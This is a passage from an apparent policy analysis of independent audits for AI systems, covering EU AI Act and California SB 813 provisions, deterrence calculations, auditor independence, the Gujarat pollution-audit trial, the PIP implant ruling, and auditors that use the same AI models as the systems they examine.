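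California's legislators have tried several times to create such a duty. Two bills that became law in 2025, one on frontier models and one on companion chatbots, required independent audits in earlier versions but not in their final form. Under the earlier version of the frontier-model bill, the results would have gone to the state's Attorney General. In a letter opposing another audit bill, business groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and objected that it lacked standards for audits and rules for auditors. The committee concluded from this that the main obstacle was the missing framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. That reading may be generous to the business groups, who had an obvious interest in delay, but the missing framework is a real problem.

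An authority that receives an audit report may still not be free to use it. If an AI system is part of a very large platform in the EU, a recital in the amended AI Act treats the platform's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act as the "first point of entry" for assessing the system. The AI Office keeps its own powers to investigate. But according to the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a platform audit found evidence of a breach of the AI Act and the company refused consent, the Office would presumably have to open its own inquiry and ask for the documents again.

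### Auditors who work for the authority

In the arrangements above, the company usually chooses the auditor. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office two ways to involve outside examiners that it chooses for the AI systems it supervises.

Under Article 75a(7), the Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. It may also borrow auditors and investigators from national authorities that agree to lend them. The Office must share the resulting information with the relevant national authorities. The article does not specify who pays. Presumably the Office does, although it could try to recover the auditor's fee as an enforcement cost if the company has broken the rules.

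Article 75(1e) concerns assessment before sale. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and builds an emotion-recognition product on it. If the product needs a third-party assessment, the company applies to the Commission instead of choosing a notified body itself. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the company pays that body directly. If the body performs badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

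The company pays the notified body, but the Commission assigns the work, so a notified body that wants more of it has to satisfy the Commission. This removes one of the usual reasons to be lenient with the company.

Both provisions pass the three tests on paper. The third test could be awkward in practice, because the AI Office would have to find fault with a product that a notified body had approved in the Commission's name. An official might hesitate, even with full legal power to do so.

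The delegated assessments will also be rare, because biometric systems are almost the only systems the Office supervises that may need a notified body. If the CV tool came from the developer of the underlying model, the Office could send its own auditor under Article 75a(7), but the developer would still do its own assessment before selling the tool. If the tool came from an unrelated software company, neither provision would apply.

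### Uncommissioned audits

Researchers, journalists and campaign groups also audit AI systems on their own initiative. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) reserve the term "third-party audit" for audits like these, by people who have no contract with the company.

Some of these audits achieved a lot with little access. In the Gender Shades study, researchers submitted photographs to commercial face-analysis services, as any customer could, and found that the services made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Several of the services later improved for Black women. In Rotterdam, journalists got much deeper access to the city's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud and found it was biased against immigrants.

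Berendt and colleagues cite Rotterdam as a case of harm that internal checks did not reveal. They also cite hiring software from the American company Workday, but this example is weaker than they suggest. In 2025 a US court allowed applicants to pursue an age-discrimination claim against Workday collectively, but it did not rule that the software discriminates. Both cases began with people outside any official audit scheme, so they are better evidence that outsiders can notice things a company does not report than that a mandatory assessment by a notified body would have caught them.

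An uncommissioned audit does not reduce the authority's powers, and a favourable result binds nobody. Its findings reach officials only if the auditor publishes them or files a complaint. The AI Office may use its powers in response to a complaint even before it opens a formal investigation. A researcher whose complaint showed that a tool treated matched CVs differently could give the Office grounds to demand the training data, which the researcher has no right to see.

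Auditors working without a company's commission can struggle to get the access they need. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the AI Act has no equivalent of the rule in the Digital Services Act that gives approved researchers access to platform data. Companies can also keep auditors out with paywalls or terms of service. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, was studying Instagram using data donated by users, but had to abandon the project after Facebook objected that it broke the platform's terms. A face-analysis service open to any paying customer is fairly easy to test, but a CV tool sold only to employers is not. Uncommissioned audits will therefore tend to cover the products that are easiest to access, which may not be the ones that do the most harm.

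### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious arrangement called regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum error rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each company must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find better or cheaper methods. Officials oversee the regulators and can take away their licences.

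This arrangement would draw on money and expertise that governments lack. It also comes closest of the five to replacing public enforcement, because private regulators would do most of the work with companies and officials would mainly oversee the regulators. Competition might reward regulators that are lenient with their clients unless the government measured the outcomes itself, which would require some of the same specialists it has trouble hiring.

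In early 2025, California's SB 813 offered civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a state-designated private organisation had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered weaker protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise.

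By June 2026 the bill no longer included the shield, and it would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors to apply. One supporter, the Omidyar Network, described the plan much as Hadfield and Clark had described theirs, with the state setting outcomes and accredited experts verifying them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission could not know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other industry.

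The governor signed a much more modest law on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not create a commission. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. No company has to hire one, but a company that does may pay it at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

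SB 813 takes no powers away from the state, and a favourable audit does not bind officials. But it fails the second test, because the designated organisations must report every year on their methods, funding and governance but need not tell the state what their audits found. The law may help buyers recognise a competent auditor, but it gives enforcers almost no information to act on.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would fill that gap for large frontier developers. Each developer would have to retain a licensed verifier and be audited twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General. Like regulatory markets, the bill uses licences, but it sends the findings to people who can act on them.

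### What audits could add to deterrence

The chance that an authority detects a breach and imposes a fine, p, was the least certain figure in the earlier deterrence calculation. Audits provide another way for the authority to learn of a breach, and the calculation can include them with three more figures:

- a is the share of companies that have an audit
- d is the chance that an audit finds a breach that exists
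- t is the chance that the auditor reports the breach truthfully to the authority

All three steps must succeed, so the chance that the audit exposes the breach is a × d × t. The breach stays hidden only if officials miss it, with probability 1 - p, and the audit fails to expose it, with probability 1 - adt. If the two are independent, the total chance of detection is

P = 1 - (1 - p)(1 - adt)

Suppose again that the CV tool's provider could save 400,000 euros by skipping bias tests and would face a fine of 5 million euros (all figures in this paragraph are invented). The fine deters the provider if the chance of paying it is above 8 per cent. With p at 2 per cent and d at 60 per cent, the results depend heavily on the other two figures.

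| Audits | a | t | Total detection | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 2% | €100,000 |
| Every company, half of breaches reported | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | €1,570,000 |
| Every company, one breach in twenty reported | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | €247,000 |
| One company in ten, every breach reported | 0.1 | 1 | 8% (7.9%) | €394,000 |

If every company is audited and auditors report half of the breaches they discover, the expected fine is almost four times the gain from skipping the tests. If they report only one in twenty, the gain again exceeds the expected fine, even though every company is still audited and the auditors are just as skilled. In this example, t, the share of discovered breaches that auditors report, has to be a little above 10 per cent for the fine to deter. Under a law like SB 813, which sends no findings to the state, t is zero and the chance of detection stays at 2 per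 cent.

The assumption of independence has a limited effect on the total. A company that fools its auditor may well fool officials too, as Volkswagen fooled the laboratories. But whatever the overlap, the total must lie between the larger of the two chances and their sum, which in the second row means between 30 and 32 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the formula counts every reported breach as punished. In Gujarat, extra inspections produced more citations but few additional severe penalties. If the authority fined only one in five of the companies that auditors reported, the audit's contribution in the second row would fall from 30 to 6 per cent. The chance of a fine would then be 7.9 per cent, slightly too low to deter a breach.

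Audits cannot make up for the low limit on small providers' fines, either. For these companies, an audit matters because it might reveal a fault they did not know about and are willing to fix, or lead the authority to withdraw the tool.

### Whether authorities would relax

Officials who know that an auditor has visited a company may inspect other companies instead. That can be a sensible use of scarce staff, but they might also stop inspecting altogether.

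In the example, the direct loss would be small. If official detection fell from 2 per cent to zero, the total in the second row would drop from 31 to 30 per cent. Even with auditors who report one breach in twenty, the audits alone would detect 3 per cent of breaches, slightly more than officials had detected by themselves. If officials stop looking altogether, overall detection falls only when adt is smaller than the original p. The danger is therefore greater where public inspectors already detect many breaches than where there are hardly any inspectors.

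But t probably depends on officials, because an auditor has more reason to report honestly if an inspector might check the same product next month and find what the audit left out. If officials relaxed and t fell from 50 to 5 per cent as a result, the total would drop from 31 to about 3 per cent. Officials should therefore check some randomly chosen companies with good audits, even though these are the companies where they least expect to find a breach.

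*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a related effect mathematically. In the model, an AI vendor chooses how much to spend on preventing harm, and its customer, such as an employer using the CV tool, then chooses how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worth less to a customer for whom switching vendors would be expensive. The vendor can therefore produce the documents its customers require and do little else, which Burnat and Davidson call "proxy compliance".

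Adding independent audits makes the vendor prevent more harm. The customer then monitors less, but only because there is less harm left to find. This cancels part of the improvement but never all of it, because monitoring would become worthwhile again if the vendor's efforts fell back to their earlier level.

In one numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.37 when switching is expensive and there are no independent audits. Cheaper switching reduces it to 0.27, and adding strong audits brings it to zero. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for any real market.

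The result is reassuring about customers but does not settle the question about authorities, because the strength of public enforcement is fixed in the model. The model also assumes the audits are independent. Burnat and Davidson accept that an audit performed for show, or by an auditor the company has captured, would add little.

Micklitz and Sartor describe a subtler change in what officials do. They regard certification bodies under the AI Act as enforcers in practice and partly in law, while public authorities monitor companies' compliance systems. An authority could be very busy with this monitoring and still rarely test a product. The three tests would not reveal the problem, because the authority would have kept its powers and received plenty of documents.

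### Certificates as a shield against lawsuits

People harmed by a company's product can also sue the company. Early versions of SB 813 would have made it harder to sue over a certified product.

One argument for protecting audited companies from lawsuits is that companies need a reason to buy voluntary audits, and this protection is a valuable one. The final version of SB 813 neither requires audits nor offers this protection, so demand will depend on customers, insurers and investors who want to see an audit.

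Under a liability shield, people harmed by a product that an auditor wrongly approved bear the loss. The shield also removes an incentive to be careful that works even when audits fail. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability that follows directly from harm makes the vendor more careful, no matter how unlikely a breach is to be detected beforehand. Real lawsuits are less dependable, since a rejected job applicant may never discover the harm, but the point holds for injuries that people can see.

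SB 813 ended with a compromise under which a company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case in a lawsuit over harm. A court can treat the audit as a sign of care and still decide that the company was careless. This rule amounts to the third test applied to judges, and it seems reasonable for regulators to follow as well. Injured people's protection will also depend on whether they can sue the auditor.

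### The cost to small companies

Some audit costs are no lower for small companies than for large ones. If an audit of a CV tool cost 50,000 euros, it would equal 0.5 per cent of turnover for a company with a turnover of 10 million euros, but only 0.005 per cent for one with a turnover of a billion. A rule meant to restrain large companies could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the Illinois bill does by covering only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This makes sense for frontier models, which only rich companies can build. It would not work for recruitment software, because a small provider's tool can rank as many applicants as a large provider's.

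The EU has mostly tried to make assessment cheaper. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The AI Act also requires conformity assessment fees to reflect a small provider's size. In California, the agency must try to let one audit satisfy several similar requirements. These measures cut paperwork, but testing the tool still takes time.

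Auditing a random sample of small providers would reduce the total cost. But in the last row of the deterrence table, auditing one company in ten narrowly failed to deter breaches, even with perfectly honest reports and a fine of 5 million euros. The authority could still use a sample to estimate how common breaches are among companies that assess themselves, which nobody currently knows.

### Audits that go out of date

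Even a thorough, honest audit describes a system only as it was when it was audited. Hartmann and colleagues note that a certificate under the AI Act can last up to five years. The limit is four years for Annex III uses such as face recognition. A substantial modification requires a new assessment sooner, and the notified body can restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

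A system can also become less suitable without any change to its code. Berendt and colleagues give the example of hate-speech detection software, which gets worse as people invent new slurs and coded expressions. Credit-scoring systems have a similar problem when market conditions change. A rule that requires a new audit only after the provider modifies the product would not cover either case.

They therefore recommend compulsory external re-audits at intervals, or continuous monitoring, and compare this to regular car inspections. The comparison supports setting a fixed date for re-audits but is less helpful in choosing the date, since software does not wear out gradually as a car does.

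More frequent audits shorten the time a breach goes undetected. Suppose a breach is equally likely to begin at any time, and each audit has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, independently of earlier ones. On average, the next audit comes half an interval after the breach begins, and missed detections add another two-thirds of an interval. Finding the breach would therefore take an average of about 14 months with annual audits and three and a half months with quarterly ones. It would take longer if the auditor kept using the same inadequate test, since each audit would tend to miss the same fault.

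Full quarterly audits would be too expensive for many small providers. A cheaper scheme would combine a yearly audit with a limited test after certain changes. The yearly audit would also cover how the provider tests its updates. For the CV tool, changes that trigger a test might include a new underlying model or a new source of training data. The provider would have to notify the auditor of such changes, so the auditor should check those notices against the provider's release records at the next yearly audit.

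Berendt and colleagues also want a central register of audit results, open to authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public. If each entry recorded which version of a system the auditor examined, an employer could check whether it was using the same version to rank applicants.

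## Independence: who chooses, pays and can sue the auditor

An audit adds to deterrence only if the auditor reports the breaches it finds. Lawmakers usually try to secure honest reports by asking for an "independent" auditor, often without saying much about what that means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord that the White House reached with large AI companies in September 2026 for calling for outside assessments without saying who may carry them out or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the omission still matters because an auditor can be independent of a company in one way and dependent on it in another.

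### What independence consists of

For an auditor of the CV tool, independence has at least five parts:

- Ownership: whether the auditor, or anyone working on the audit, has a financial stake in the provider.
- Selection: who picks the auditor and who can replace it.
- Payment: who pays, how much, and whether the amount depends on the result.
- Other business: whether the auditor also sells the provider advice or other services, or hopes to.
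- Control of the evidence: who produces the records that the auditor relies on, and who could alter them.

The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, so even that body lacks two of the five parts. Ownership is a more awkward problem in frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the experts who could audit the leading developers hold shares in them. It proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and letting other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

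### Why a replaceable auditor has reason to be lenient

Suppose the auditor finds that the CV tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. A truthful report may cost it the client. An auditor that cares only about money would gain by hiding the fault if

R > q × L

where R is the profit it expects from keeping the client, q is the probability that someone exposes the false report, and L is what the auditor would then lose in other clients, damages and perhaps its licence.

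Suppose, with invented figures, that the auditor makes a profit of 10,000 euros a year from this provider and hopes to keep it as a client for five more years, so that R is 50,000 euros. If the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, the auditor is financially better off being honest only if L is above 2.5 million euros. If an authority re-checked one audit in five, and a re-check always exposed the fault, L would only have to be above 250,000 euros.

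A provider can influence an auditor's findings without a bribe if the auditor knows the provider can hire someone else. Providers can also look for a lenient auditor before signing a contract. If they do, strict auditors lose business even if no auditor ever changes a finding.

A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in California's SB 813, covers only this year's fee and not R, the fees for later years. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. Evaluators who charge nothing face similar pressure, because a frontier developer that dislikes a report can refuse them access to its next model.

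Reputation has the opposite effect, because an auditor known for approving faulty products may lose the trust of buyers and officials, which raises L. But this only helps if the faults are discovered.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, the Indian state where extra inspections did little, also had private pollution audits, which its High Court introduced in 1996 because inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

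The system's safeguards required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for false reports. Regulators, auditors and plants still all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

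Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have a private audit and put a randomly chosen half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
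2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

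Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what they should have reported.

The old system was about as bad as was widely believed. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors had put 73 per cent of the readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, presumably so that they would pass without looking suspiciously low.

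| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that re-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Violations that auditors reported for every 100 that re-checks found, all pollutants | about 35 | about 86 |

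The last row is calculated from the trial's average compliance rates. Duflo and colleagues describe the same improvement by saying that auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant's reading as legal when it was not. The particulate figures show that some false reporting remained.

In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Firms in this position reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the difference came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors joining the better-paid scheme.

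About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that may be due to chance.

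The regulator usually saved heavy penalties for extreme polluters, which probably explains why only they cut their pollution. When inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. An honest audit report therefore did not change much for a plant slightly over the limit.

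The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and the researchers estimated the benefits at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative and warn that the re-checkers might collude with the auditors over a longer period.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it does not show how much each contributed or whether any would work alone. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped just as it began. But the researchers argue that the parts need each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings. With re-checks alone, plants could still choose lenient auditors. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measuring has good reason not to measure.

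### What carries over to AI

A provider that hires its own auditor for a CV tool faces the same conflict of interest as a Gujarati textile plant that hires its own, and Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict exists in every market for third-party audits.

The remedy is harder to copy for AI because it relies on pollution having a true value. Two competent people who measure the same chimney on similar days should get similar results, so the regulator can treat a large difference as an error and cut the auditor's pay. Some findings about AI can be checked in the same way. If an auditor reports that changing the name on a CV moves a candidate by half a place on average, a re-checker can test this by running the same CVs through the same version of the tool. The provider would have to keep a copy of that version.

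Other findings have no such value. The AI Act requires a provider's risk management to be adequate and its human oversight to be effective, and two honest auditors may disagree about whether they are. Paying auditors for agreeing with a re-checker on these questions would teach them to guess what the re-checker thinks. A re-check can still establish whether the auditor read the documents, interviewed the people it lists and gave reasons for its conclusions. That would catch auditors who did no work, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

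AI auditors can also be lenient without falsifying results. An auditor could test the CV tool for bias against women but not against older applicants, or test it only on the job categories where it does well. The numbers in the report would all be correct, and repeating the same tests would confirm them. Re-checkers therefore need to choose some tests of their own.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. It does little to secure independence if only three firms are qualified and two of them have worked for the company before. The Gujarat scheme could draw on dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them wanted to take part than it could use. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised workforce for assessing safety is only a few hundred full-time people worldwide.

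### Private auditors in other industries

The trial concerned one state and one kind of audit, but studies of other private auditors have found similar results. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and when the individual auditor had been to that factory before. They also reported fewer when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male.

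These correlations may not be causal. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay, and a factory may have fixed the problems an auditor found before the same auditor returned. But the payment pattern is consistent with the results of the Gujarat trial, which randomly assigned who paid.

*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Short and Toffel) reviews research on financial auditors and monitors of government programmes and factories. Monitors tended to be more lenient if they had a long relationship with the company, could sell it other services, or faced more competition. The finding on competition is a problem for AI policy, which generally treats a larger market of auditors as a good thing. More auditors would add capacity, but they would also give companies that choose their own auditor more chances to find a lenient one.

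### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as the notified body for its breast implants. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed.

By then PIP was insolvent, so Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland. She asked for 40,000 euros and a declaration that TÜV Rheinland would be liable for any future losses. She argued that it could have discovered the wrong silicone by looking at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

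The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty under the medical devices directive to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations under the directive, including checking that the manufacturer followed its approved quality system and deciding whether the certificate could stand.

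The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determines when those people can claim damages. National rules must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to bring. In Germany, a claim like Schmitt's could succeed only if TÜV Rheinland had broken a contract or a rule meant to protect people in her position.

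Lawyers drew different lessons from the ruling. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) presented it as some comfort for certifiers, while Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* emphasised that patients might be able to sue them. Both readings are fair, because the ruling kept certifiers' routine duties light but left open the possibility of liability, without saying how much a certifier would have to get wrong to be liable.

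In the PIP case, the company's control of the evidence is a clearer problem than any leniency by the auditor toward a paying client, which the ruling does not establish. TÜV Rheinland's job was to audit PIP's quality system. An auditor that sees only the records and premises a company has prepared for it will not discover hidden materials, even if it is honest and has no financial ties to the company.

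Under the duty that the court described, a notified body must investigate further once it has evidence of a problem. A body that checks very little will seldom have such evidence, so unless the law also sets a minimum level of checking, a notified body might check less to limit its liability.

The ruling interpreted the medical device rules of the time, so it does not settle what auditors owe the public under the AI Act. A person wrongly identified by a face-recognition system could make an argument similar to Schmitt's against the notified body that certified the system. A job applicant rejected by an AI system would have no notified body to sue, and if the provider had voluntarily hired an auditor, the applicant would have no contract with it and might never learn that it existed.

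### Auditors that run on the auditee's model

Auditors increasingly use AI in their own work. An auditor might, for instance, have a language model read thousands of the CV tool's written assessments and flag the unfair ones. If the tool runs on the same model, both may fail to recognise the same kinds of unfairness, even if the auditor has no financial ties to the provider.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes a way to grade this. The protocol is for audits of AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a simple tool that scores applications for a human to decide on needs only a conventional audit. But the question about shared models arises whenever an auditor uses AI to judge AI.

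The protocol grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence. "Principal" means whoever controls the auditor, and "substrate" means the models, software and hosting that a system depends on.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditor's tools share with the audited system | Evidence: who could falsify the records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model, software and hosting | The system, its operator or its provider |
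| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some software or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only before it commits the record to a signed log |
| 3 | An auditor that someone else appoints and pays | No AI components | Only someone who defeats the security technology that produced the record |

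The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it uses the audited system's own model to examine that system's account of itself.

The mathematics behind the substrate grade is simple. Suppose the provider's system and the auditor's software each miss a certain kind of fault with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss the fault is

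p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 10 per cent and the misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 1 per cent of faults get past both. That share rises to 5.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and to the full 10 per cent at a correlation of 1, where the auditor adds nothing.

Hiring more auditors does not fix a weakness they all share. If the correlation between any two auditors is ρ, n auditors provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that is less than two independent auditors, however many are hired. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine language models from seven families, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Using another company's model therefore helps less than one might hope. For the top grade, Ghanem and Al-Bander also want checks that do not rely on AI, such as a short program that compares how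 often the CV tool shortlists men and women.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would uncover. In the worst case, an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family would find and report 9 per cent of the faults that the audited system missed. An in-house team with unrelated tools and secure records would reach 52 per cent. Both figures come from assumed values, as Ghanem and Al-Bander say, so they don't establish that the auditor's tools matter more than who pays.

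The model assumes that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds, which looks generous in light of the Gujarat trial. Gujarat's ordinary auditors, who were also paid by the companies they audited, reported about 35 violations for every 100 that existed. The comparison is rough, because those 100 include violations the auditors never looked for. But if 35 per cent replaced 90 in the model, an audit with the best tools and records would uncover 30 per cent of faults when the auditee pays the auditor and 86 per cent when a regulator appoints the auditor. In the published version, the figures are 77 and 86 per cent.

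The protocol also scores notified bodies too high. Ghanem and Al-Bander give them a 3 for principal independence, but the provider normally chooses and pays them, which is a 2 under the protocol's definition. Schmitt's notified body would also have scored a 2.

Despite these problems, the three questions are worth asking of any AI audit, and the answers would be easy to publish. An employer learns more from being told who paid for the audit, which model the auditor used and who kept the logs than from reading "independent audit" on a CV tool's website.

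### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the authority | The auditee cannot shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | The authority must know who is competent, and there must be enough auditors to choose from |
| Pooled fees | The auditor does not depend on the auditee for its fee | Someone must collect the money and set the rates |
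| Rotation | No auditor can count on keeping a client for long | Knowledge of the system is lost, and the auditee may still pick the successor |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experts are available |
| Bans on consulting | Auditors do not check their own advice or use audits to sell more of it | Audits may cost more, and some firms may prefer to keep consulting |
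| Re-checks | False or careless findings become risky | Some of the work is done twice, and matters of judgement are hard to re-check |
| Liability to third parties | Auditors bear some of the harm from a bad audit | Insurance costs rise, and people must know they were harmed |

In the formula for the auditor's incentives, assignment and rotation reduce R, re-checks raise q, and liability raises L. A policy that changes only one of these terms can fail because of the others. Gujarat already limited an auditor to three years with the same plant, but the reports were still mostly false. Each plant could still choose its next auditor, so a reputation for leniency continued to help auditors win work.

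Assigning auditors to companies has the best evidence, though the trial tested it only in combination with other changes. The EU will use a form of assignment when the Commission delegates certain assessments to a notified body, but the company will still pay that body directly. If the Commission sets no minimum fee, a notified body could quote a low price and do too little work.

Under a common fund, auditees would no longer pay their auditors directly. Every provider of recruitment software might pay into the fund, with larger companies paying more, and the authority would pay the auditors. A flat fee was good enough in Gujarat because the plants were fairly alike. AI systems vary much more, and auditors would lose money on the complicated ones under a flat fee, so the fund would need several rates. If a full audit costs 50,000 euros and the authority re-checks one in five by repeating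 it, the average cost rises by 10,000 euros per audit, though repeating only the main tests would be cheaper.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI. Insurers have a strong interest in accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Having them pay works for harms that lead to claims, but a biased CV tool would seldom lead to any. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, saying there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. But they wanted progress by the end of 2026, before the industry became used to the present arrangement.

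For frontier AI, some standard safeguards would exclude too many potential auditors. Professional rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist firm could hardly keep each client below that share. A long cooling-off period would also exclude people who have recently left a developer and know its systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting such people work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no such ties. That seems a reasonable compromise as long as the lead auditor is competent enough to disagree with them.

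Liability is attractive because it doesn't require an official to choose or check auditors, and because it compensates victims, which none of the other remedies does. But an auditor that fears lawsuits may narrow the scope of its audits, fill its reports with disclaimers or avoid risky products, and small audit firms may struggle to get insurance. Legislators could limit these effects by making auditors liable only for carelessness or by capping damages. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, with the protection designed so that victims still have someone to sue.

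For CV tools, the most promising approach is probably Gujarat's combination of assigned auditors, a common fund and re-checks, with pay for accuracy limited to results that someone can measure. Banning auditors from selling consulting to their audit clients would be a sensible addition, and it has relatively few drawbacks where consultants who do not audit can do that work. Liability would be more useful for AI in medical devices, where the harm is easier to see.

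### Whether close, repeated work builds expertise

Auditors and companies often object that keeping auditors at a distance from their clients can make audits more expensive and less thorough. An auditor who has followed a CV tool through three versions knows where the awkward code is, which tests the engineers tend to skip and whom to ask about the training data. A new auditor may spend the first weeks learning the system at the provider's expense, and may miss faults that the previous auditor would have caught.

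Duflo and colleagues accept part of this. A pollution auditor can measure a chimney in a day, but a financial auditor has to learn a company's books, so for complex work they suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. AI audits are closer to financial audits in this respect.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the factory audit research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that experienced and highly trained auditors were the strictest, while auditors with continuing ties to a factory found and cited fewer violations. Experience of many factories was thus associated with stricter audits and familiarity with one factory with laxer ones, a distinction the objection overlooks. An auditor of recruitment software could likewise gain expertise by examining ten different CV tools.

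Some knowledge applies to only one system, though, and this is probably a bigger problem for software than for factories. A fixed, non-renewable term would solve much of it. If the authority appointed an auditor to a CV tool for four years, the auditor would have time to learn the system and no contract renewal to seek. It would hand its test data and working papers to its successor, who would have the means and a reason to point out anything it had missed.

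## Accreditation: who checks that the auditor is competent

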